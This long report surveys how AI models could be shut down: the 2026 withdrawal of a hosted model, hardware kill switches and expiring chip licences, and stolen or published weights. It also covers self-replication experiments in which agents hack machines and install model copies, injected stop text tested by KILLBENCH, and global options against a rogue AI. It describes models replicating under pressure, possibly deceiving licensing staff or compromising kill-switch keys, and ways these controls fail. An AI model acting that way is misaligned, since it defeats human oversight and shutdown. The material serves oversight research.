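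Turning the models back on took much longer than turning them off. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On June 26, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, and the cloud platforms were to follow.

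The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers in one evening, even where other companies sell access to it. It is poor evidence about whether a developer could shut down a model that has escaped control, because Anthropic knew where to cut access and neither model resisted. The company also kept the weights, so it could bring Fable 5 back within a day of getting permission.

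### The cost of stopping

A model that had been in service for two years would have been much harder to withdraw, because switching gets harder as a company builds more of its work around one model. Anthropic had recently announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, which was to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products on it for banks, healthcare providers and public bodies. Ayub (2026), in *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call*, argued that Claude was becoming infrastructure for such organisations, and that infrastructure, unlike software, cannot be replaced. That overstates the difficulty, since customers did move to other models in June.

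If a bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud and the model is switched off, the bank must either hold the payments or let them through unchecked. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records can go back to reading them in full if it still has enough ward staff. Mondaq's briefing gives the example of an accountancy practice whose agent takes on new clients, runs compliance checks and sets up billing. The practice might tolerate a few days without the agent, but a few weeks could be disastrous.

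Customers would have little claim to compensation. Under Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in the same briefing, the company can suspend its service when the law prohibits it and is not liable for the customer's losses. This makes a legally required stop cheaper for the developer, though it still loses revenue and goodwill. Small firms may suffer most. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can afford to use a range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few.

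The usual remedy is to fall back on an older model. Cosmic, a software vendor, automatically moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to its article *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. The older model may perform worse, and a regulated business may have to validate it before using it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data restrictions and promises to customers before they switch. Fallback also fails if the older model has the same flaw or if the developer has to stop all its models at once.

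Another drawback of automatic fallback is that it can keep a misbehaving agent running. Cosmic's agents kept working after their model became unavailable, as intended. A misbehaving agent with the same setup would keep its task, tools and credentials and continue on another model. A company therefore needs a way to turn off the fallback together with the agent.

Dependence also makes people slower to stop a system. On average, stopping is worthwhile when the probability that an alarm is real, multiplied by the harm that stopping would prevent, is greater than the cost of stopping. If the harm would be $1 billion and stopping costs $10 million, the chance that the alarm is real must exceed 1 percent. If customers come to depend on the model and the cost rises to $200 million, the chance must exceed 20 percent. The operator then needs more evidence before stopping the model, and the harm may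 grow while the operator gathers it.

In practice, the delay could be longer than this calculation implies. Stopping the model is certain to cause losses, partly for the company that has to decide, while much of the possible harm from leaving it running would fall on outsiders. An employee who shuts down a bank's fraud screening over a false alarm will have to justify the decision. False alarms also make the next decision harder. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

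For a catastrophic danger, *H* is so large that a stop is worthwhile even when *C* is high and the evidence is weak. That helps only if the person on duty recognises the danger as catastrophic, and early signs may look like an ordinary fault. Lowering *C* is more dependable. A company that has rehearsed working without its main model knows what it would lose during a stop, and a developer that can remove one tool or suspend one account can act before it has enough evidence to justify a full shutdown.

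## Shutdown controls in chips and data centres

A shutdown command on a developer's own servers works only if the developer chooses to send it, and it stops the model completely only if nobody else has a copy. A thief who had stolen the weights would not shut the model down, and a company that disagreed with its government about the danger might refuse to. Both would still need computers to run the model, so some researchers propose building a switch into the hardware that would work no matter who holds the weights.

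### Why hardware is an attractive place for a switch

People can copy weights and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever has it can keep others from using it by disconnecting a cable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for governing AI through chips on this contrast. It also argues that large AI systems are hard to hide, because training and serving frontier models typically takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw more than 100 megawatts. By one estimate it cites, only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

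Very few companies can make the chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government that got two or three of these companies to add a control to their products would put it in most of the world's new AI chips. This would leave nearly all other computing unaffected, since data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

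Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are running a dangerous AI system or a bank's accounts. An owner could also hide the chips underground or inside another industrial plant, at some extra cost.

### From the circuit breaker to the chip

The proposals differ a great deal in how close they are to use.

| Mechanism | What it does | State in early December 2026 |
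|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or network | Stops or isolates a whole site | Exists |
| Remote disabling of chips | Turns off chosen chips on a signed order | Proposed |
| Proof of what a chip is running | The chip signs a report on itself | Exists for identity and configuration; proposed for the task |
| Location check | Estimates where a chip is | Monitoring software in use; tamper-resistant hardware version proposed |
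| Expiring licence | Stops a chip unless somebody renews its permission | Proposed, with one design for chips already on sale |

Cutting the power to a large data centre needs no new technology, but staff have to shut off the backup batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. Disconnecting the network is gentler on the machines and cuts off an agent inside the building from the outside world. However, the chips keep computing, so a training run that fits inside the building can continue.

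*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of many such measures. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. The paper rates data-centre-level controls, data centre inspections and the tracking of chip shipments through manufacturers "High", meaning that no technological hurdle remains. But shutting down a data centre still requires the cooperation of somebody with access to the site, and many data centres rent machines to a large number of customers, who would all lose service.

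Remote disabling would not require anyone at the site. A regulator or the manufacturer would send a signed order, and a small processor on the chip would verify the signature and block further computation. An owner who wanted to keep using the chip could prevent this by disconnecting it from outside networks before the order arrived.

The sender also has to know which chips to disable. Attestation, in which a chip proves what it is and what software it has loaded, can help identify them. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. A checker then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. Nvidia's two latest generations of AI chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can already confirm in this way that their components are genuine and their configuration intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence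 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Sastry and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which a chip proves to a regulator that its owner is using it legitimately. That is much harder, because approved software can run dangerous models as well as safe ones.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip has to sign its reply, or a decoy machine in an approved country could answer for it.

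Working prototypes of location tracking exist on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, also reports demonstrations on H100s. Barnett and colleagues had rated location tracking "Low", their grade for technology without a functional prototype. However, they were grading a version that relies on secure hardware, while the CAIS Action Fund describes software added to data that the chips already transmit, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Software is quicker to introduce than secure hardware, but a determined owner can deceive it more easily.

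Nvidia sells its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software collects data from a program that customers install on their servers, and it can estimate a chip's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software only reads data, and Jacobs noted at its launch, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, that Nvidia might see one of its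 chips in a forbidden country and still have no technical means of turning it off.

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence can stop a chip even if its owner blocks shutdown orders. It works like a dead man's switch on a train, stopping the chip unless permission to continue arrives, so cutting the connection leads to a shutdown. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another licence.

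The cryptography is ordinary. The regulator signs a short message that names the chip and the amount of use allowed. The chip checks the signature with a public key, which lets it recognise a genuine licence but not make one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued that some existing chips could do this within a year through new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, if they had three common security features:

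- Firmware verification makes the chip reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, so the owner cannot install a version that skips the licence check.
- Rollback protection keeps the owner from going back to an older, properly signed version that never had the check.
- Secure memory that survives a loss of power lets the chip remember which licences it has used, so the owner cannot use one twice.

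Public documents suggested to Petrie that the H100 already had all three.

How quickly such a scheme stops a chip depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose a licence lasts 24 hours and the chip fetches a new one only when the old one runs out. If the regulator stops renewing licences at a random moment, the chip runs for another 12 hours on average and 24 at most. A one-hour licence cuts the average to 30 minutes and the maximum to an hour. But with one-hour licences, a breakdown of the licensing service would also stop every chip within an hour, because a chip shuts down whenever it fails to get a new licence, whatever the reason.

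Operators would want their chips to renew early so that they keep running during such failures. A chip that renews its 24-hour licence every hour always has at least 23 hours left, so it can keep running through an outage of almost a day. A deliberate stop then also takes at least 23 hours. Adjusting the timing cannot remove this trade-off, because chips that can run through an outage can run for just as long after licences are deliberately withheld.

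If licence renewals were cut off, training would stop sooner than inference. When a data centre's 24-hour licences expire at random times and each chip renews only at expiry, about half the chips could still answer customers 12 hours after renewals end. A large training run can stall when a few chips drop out, and with 1,000 chips and no spares, the first licence would run out after about a minute and a half on average.

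A licence measured in computation lasts twice as long if the chip runs at half speed, and the owner can save it for later by leaving the chip idle. A licence measured in hours avoids this but needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Both kinds could work at sites without an internet connection, an advantage that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) stresses in presenting licences as a "pause button" for governments. Someone would have to deliver the licences to those sites in person, which is feasible once a month but hardly once an hour. An operator with a month's licences could keep running for a month after the regulator wanted a stop.

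Petrie acknowledges that without changes to the hardware, the firmware version is vulnerable to attack by someone with physical access to the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across future chips. Each would check for a current authorisation and stop essential operations without one. An attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip, whereas finding one weak point is usually enough. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, on chips that have tens of billions.

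No chipmaker has announced a product with these blocks. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through chips "highly speculative" because its feasibility and robustness were unproven, and Barnett and colleagues still graded it "Low" a year later. Chips take years to design and manufacture, so a hardware version could not help if an emergency happened soon.

### Who else could use the switch

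Nvidia rejects built-in kill switches altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published a statement in English and Chinese in August 2025, the week after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips. The statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and that a control that can disable them remotely is a single point of failure for all of them. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car.

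Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers might not buy chips that Washington could turn off. Part of its argument is about secret backdoors, but a licensing scheme could be public, with its code open to inspection. Sastry and colleagues would limit such controls to industrial AI chips, which would exempt most of the medical scanners and game consoles on Nvidia's list.

The single point of failure is a harder problem. Thousands of security blocks on a chip do not help if they all accept licences signed with the same key. A thief with that key could issue unlimited licences, making the switch useless. An attacker who disabled the licensing service could stop every chip that depended on it.

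Dividing the authority reduces both dangers. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to sign, just as several people are needed to unlock American nuclear weapons. If a licence needs signatures from any three of five bodies, a thief has to steal three keys, and the service can continue after the loss of any two bodies. But if only two of the five want an emergency stop, the other three can keep the chips running.

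The attacker might also be an AI system. Sastry and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could manipulate a disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure. It could also try to obtain licences for its own chips. The danger grows with hacking ability, and OpenAI has already released a model that it rates Critical in cybersecurity. A hardware switch does not depend on a model's willingness to stop, but it relies on firmware and keys that a capable model might compromise, and on licensing staff it might deceive. Sastry and colleagues conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

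The parking-brake comparison is about coercion, because a country that licensed chips used abroad could threaten to stop another country's computers in a trade dispute. Buyers who feared this would look for other suppliers, leaving fewer chips that the switch could reach. American export controls have already strengthened China's incentive to build a chip industry without American involvement, according to Sastry and colleagues. A switch in American chips would probably strengthen it further.

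### Nvidia's own alternative

About a year after its statement, Nvidia launched Sentry, a product that the press called a kill switch. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one that runs an AI agent. It inspects the agent's requests and the responses to them, verifies identities and enforces rules on which data, tools and services the agent may use, according to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*. A companion program, OpenShell, keeps the agent in an isolated environment that permits nothing by default. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine the agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross that environment's boundary.

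This fits Nvidia's position in 2025, when it objected to controls beyond the user's reach but accepted software that the user controls. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch. Sentry stops an agent and leaves the chips running. It can act so fast because it follows rules written in advance, so an agent can do harm with tools it has permission to use and never trigger it. Sentry could help a company whose agent misbehaves, but it is no use against a company or a thief that wants the agent to continue.

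### The Chip Security Act

The United States Congress is closer to requiring chip tracking than to requiring off switches in chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The article also reported that prosecutors charged three people that month with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

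The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out beforehand. This objection doesn't depend on legal expertise, and nuclear inspectors visit at short notice to prevent the same kind of evasion.

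None of this would let anyone turn a chip off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, found that a draft of the act avoided mandatory kill switches, barred any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The act could still make a later kill switch more useful, because officials would know where more of the chips were.

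Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up without a proper licence. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said in November 2026 that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

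Whether industry could comply is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the remark. Nvidia later decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds, which supports Foster on tracking but is little evidence that licences are feasible, because they have to withstand an owner who is trying to break them.

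### Chips without a switch

Chips already in use would not have a shutdown switch even if Congress required one tomorrow. Petrie proposes using new firmware to add licences to some of them, but owners would have to install the firmware, and those who expected to need an unlicensed chip would not install it.

This weakness shrinks as the industry adds chips that have the switch. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's computing power for AI will increase tenfold in two years. If that happened and every new chip had a switch, the older chips would provide at most a tenth of the total, though that could still be enough to run many copies of a model. Until manufacturers add the switch, every year of delay leaves more uncontrolled chips in the world.

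Running a model may not require advanced chips at all. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, but a single copy runs on far fewer, and engineers can often compress a model to fit cheaper hardware. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on large computing sites cannot reliably reach small numbers of copies on ordinary computers. They also describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for $200, using one GPU.

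They reply that the most capable models at any given time will probably still need the largest data centres, so chip controls would continue to cover them even as older abilities came to need fewer chips. This is a good argument for regulating development but a weaker one for an emergency stop, because the need to stop a system depends on how much harm it can do, not on whether a better one exists elsewhere. If a model that needs 10,000 chips is dangerous, an equally capable successor that needs only 100 is just as dangerous, and a switch confined to large data centres might no longer reach it.

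## Stopping copies that run elsewhere

A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it can't shut down a copy on a computer it doesn't control. A copy can end up there if the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies itself.

### Published weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer. A shutdown order could require the developer and hosting sites such as Hugging Face to take down the model's files, which would prevent new downloads from those sites. It could also require cloud companies to stop offering the model as a ready-made service. People who had already downloaded the files could still run the model and share copies.

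The number of possible hosts depends mostly on how much memory the model needs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the requirements for several Qwen models, which are published by the Chinese company Alibaba. One with 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up about 119 gigabytes. It runs on two Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, or about $3,600 to $5,800 for a month of continuous use. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour and is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards.

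The largest published models have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fit on seven chips, so the model could run on one standard eight-chip server, which a university department or a criminal gang could afford.

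Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by switching off a hosted one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that led a government to withdraw a hosted model would appear in a downloadable one within a year, and there would be no operator the government could order to withdraw that model.

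The only reliable way to prevent copies of an open model from running elsewhere is to act before the model is published. Barnett and colleagues list limits on releasing dangerous open models among their measures for a halt, and see no technological hurdle to them. The limits would be politically difficult, because many companies and researchers depend on open models and every country with a capable developer would have to agree.

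### Stolen weights

A shutdown order sent to the developer would not stop a stolen copy. Officials would have to find out who has it and where it runs. They could then order a cloud company to close the thief's account, or have the police seize the machines. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the weights and was running them in its own data centre, court orders would have no effect, and chip controls might be the only technical option.

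A thief usually has a reason to keep a stolen model secret, because it is worth less once everyone has it. A stolen model would therefore probably run in fewer places than a published one, but investigators would have no download page or customer list to start from, and the developer might not know about the theft.

The size of the files gives the developer its best chance to intervene. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes to copy. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one gigabyte an hour, copying them would take five days, and staff would have time to notice the theft. The limit would not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a disk.

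Barnett and colleagues grade the security of model weights "Medium", meaning that it still needs significant effort in practice. They give a "Low" grade to a more ambitious idea, making a model run only on particular hardware so that a stolen file would be hard to use elsewhere.

### Models that copy themselves

The agent in the earlier wholesaler example copied only its loop, so every copy still depended on the developer's servers. A model that also copies its weights no longer depends on those servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, counts a system as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working copy of its weights, code and software environment on other machines without human supervision.

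A shutdown order could still stop the original, but each copy would need its own shutdown by whoever controls the machine it runs on. Unlike a thief, that person would probably want to help, since the agent has in effect broken into their computer, though they may not know it is there.

AISI's RepliBench suite tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers: obtaining money and computing power, copying out its weights, setting up the copy and keeping it running. AISI runs the tasks in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulates outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. The RepliBench paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Early models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security,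 but struggled with the identity checks that businesses run on new customers.

AISI's trends report found that success on self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. AISI says these skills are improving only in controlled, simplified environments. It also treats the tests as stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes, because a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do each of them separately might still fail to combine them.

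Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in 2026 for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. They put an agent on one machine and told it to break into a second and install a working model there. The second machine ran a web application with one deliberate weakness and no defences. A run succeeded only if the installed model answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because they had no access to their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers.

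| Model | Runs in which it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
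| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Most of these rates are based on a few dozen runs, so the gap between 19 and 33 percent could be chance, but the rise from 6 to 81 percent across three versions of Claude within a year is far too large to be. Refusals lower the success rates across all runs considerably (GPT-5.4's was only 15 percent), but they offer little protection against a person who wants the copies, because they were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the request.

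Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one prompt to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, the new copy attacked the third, and so on. The chain ran without human help for 2 hours and 41 minutes, until the researchers stopped it.

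Most chains still fail. In repeated laboratory runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third, again leaving out refusals. With one attempt at each step, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. But an agent loose on the internet could retry on other machines, so the low success rate would slow its spread but might not stop it.

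### From the laboratory to the internet

The Palisade experiment left out what may be the hardest step, finding suitable machines. The researchers gave the agent the name of each target, while an agent on its own would have to search the internet for machines that are reachable, badly protected and equipped with enough AI chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, since few servers on the public internet have suitable chips. The experiment's targets also lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that a business would normally have, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them.

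Agents have hacked systems with real defences as well as easy targets. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. But a copy also has to remain on the machine it breaks into. It uses expensive chips that the owner may want back, shows up in electricity use and cloud bills, and disappears if the owner reinstalls the machine's software. The Palisade chain lasted under three hours and faced none of these problems.

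To copy itself elsewhere, a frontier model would also have to get its weights out of the developer's data centre and find much more hardware than a small Qwen model needs. A capable agent could avoid both problems by installing a smaller open-weight model to carry on its task, as the Claude and GPT models did in the experiment. These smaller models would be less capable than the original, but the developer could not switch them off.

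By late 2025, AISI had no evidence that models attempted to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the tested models attempted it under operational pressure, when they had access to a system for managing many machines. The two findings are compatible, since an agent whose job is to keep a service running has a reason to start another copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one such test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services to reclaim resources.

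### How quickly copies could come back

Suppose one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every 6 hours. After 48 hours, there are 256 copies. Defenders then find and remove 99 percent of them in a single sweep. The two or three that remain need between six and seven doublings to regain the old number, which takes about 40 hours.

Six hours is slower than the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took in the Palisade experiment, but the example otherwise favors the AI by assuming that every copy always finds a free, suitable computer and that nobody removes copies except during the sweep. On the real internet, the copies would use up the easiest machines first, and owners would fix the weakness that let them in. If only 300 machines were vulnerable, growth would have nearly stopped by the time of the sweep.

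Defenders who keep removing copies do much better than those who make one large effort. If the copies double every 6 hours and defenders remove half of them after each doubling, the number stays constant. If they remove 60 percent, the population shrinks by a fifth every 6 hours and would fall from 256 to about one in roughly six days. A second 99 percent sweep a day after the first would work faster still, because the two or three survivors would have grown to about 41, and the sweep would leave fewer than one on average.

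These calculations assume that the surviving copies are as easy to find as those already removed. In practice, the first sweep removes the most conspicuous copies and leaves those on machines that nobody monitors, so the defenders' success rate would fall with each sweep.

Slowing the spread also makes removal easier. If the copies doubled every 12 hours instead of every 6, defenders would need to remove only about 29 percent every 6 hours to hold the number steady. But defenders would have to find the copies much sooner than companies usually find intruders. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days for businesses. In that time, copies doubling every 6 hours could double 40 times if they never ran out of machines.

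### Finding copies and slowing them down

The first emergency measure Barnett and colleagues list is to track down the hardware running the AI, for example through its internet address. If the copies are in a few data centres that are easy to locate, investigators can shut them off. If they run on many home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, finding them all could be "effectively impossible". Tools that recognise AI-written text might help, but they would have difficulty distinguishing a rogue copy's output from text that legitimate users generate with the same model.

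A self-replicating agent leaves traces because it moves very large files, keeps AI chips busy and starts new server programs. But companies working with AI do the same things every day, according to Air and colleagues. The agents in the researchers' tests also varied how they transferred the files and set up the copies, so a detection rule written for one copy might miss the next.

Other measures in Barnett and colleagues' list would make it harder for copies to obtain resources:

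- Cloud providers, financial services and sites that offer online work could verify that their customers are real people.
- Security teams could look for weaknesses across many systems in advance and repair them before an AI uses them.
- Public campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with a rogue AI, which might otherwise pay or persuade them to help.

Identity checks are the most immediately useful of these measures, since early models did badly on them in tests. But they don't stop an AI from hijacking computers, and an AI could get past them if a person lent it an account. Fixing security weaknesses makes hijacking harder, but it is slow because millions of separate owners have to fix their own machines.

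### Stopping an agent with words

Another proposal is to stop a copy without finding the computer it runs on. An agent that browses the web has to read the pages it visits, so a website's owner could place text there that makes it halt. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, by Lee, Kim and Park, introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often this works.

The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data, harassing someone or scanning a shop's website for security flaws. They placed text meant to stop the agent on the second page each agent visited, and recorded whether it stopped at once, stopped partway or carried on to the end. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen model with its safety training removed.

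The main score leaves out runs in which the agent refused before it saw the text. If the agent refused on its own in 40 of 100 runs and stopped after reading the text in another 30, the score would be 30 out of the remaining 60, or 50 percent.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text for stopping AI agents. AutoGuard, a text the researchers selected by trying many candidates on other models, stopped 47 percent of agents on average. A handwritten command to stop worked on 46 percent, a legal warning citing computer-misuse laws on 23 percent, and a string of characters optimised by computer on 4 percent. Results depended heavily on the model. AutoGuard stopped an image-reading agent built on Grok-4.3 98 percent of the time, while the average across all four texts was 9 percent against Gemma4.

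The agents that most need stopping were generally harder to stop. When an agent had instructions to ignore stop signals on web pages, AutoGuard's score fell to 16 percent and the handwritten command's to 8 percent. Anyone deliberately running a harmful agent could easily add such instructions. AutoGuard still stopped the model without safety training in 39 percent of runs, although the legal warning had almost no effect on it.

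The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. On 250 harmless tasks, an agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded 79 percent of the time on ordinary pages, 22 percent with AutoGuard present and under 1 percent with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would disrupt fewer harmless tasks, but a legitimate agent would still fail on those pages.

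KILLBENCH measures only whether an agent obeys a text it has read, so its rates are upper limits. A real agent might never visit the page, or might drop the text while processing it. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once and tested only web agents. An agent copying its weights from server to server may rarely read web pages. Even when the text works, it ends only one task, and the program on the hidden computer can start the next.

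Using text on a web page to stop an agent also conflicts with ordinary security. It works because models sometimes obey instructions they find in web pages, and criminals can use the same weakness to hijack a customer's agent. Developers are trying to remove this weakness. The more they succeed, the less a website owner will be able to stop an agent this way, unless developers build in a stop signal that agents can verify and criminals cannot forge.

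### Worldwide measures

If copies had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider shutting down the infrastructure they all depend on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three ways to do this. Vermeer chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

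The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires on the ground, enough to damage unprotected electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre conductor. But a building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer considers the actual damage impossible to know without setting off a real pulse.

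A single explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses might wreck electricity grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, yet leave copies in shielded buildings or in backups intact. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met. He also notes that if officials know which data centres are involved, they could cut the power instead.

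The second option is to shut down the internet. This would stop copies from spreading and coordinating, and in the doubling example it would hold the number at 256 while people removed them. The internet has no central switch, however, and Vermeer examines three partial substitutes:

- The largest backbone networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Most traffic would then fail, but many of these networks are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
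- The operators of the root servers, which stand at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are based in American territory, which makes this the most tractable method. Stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

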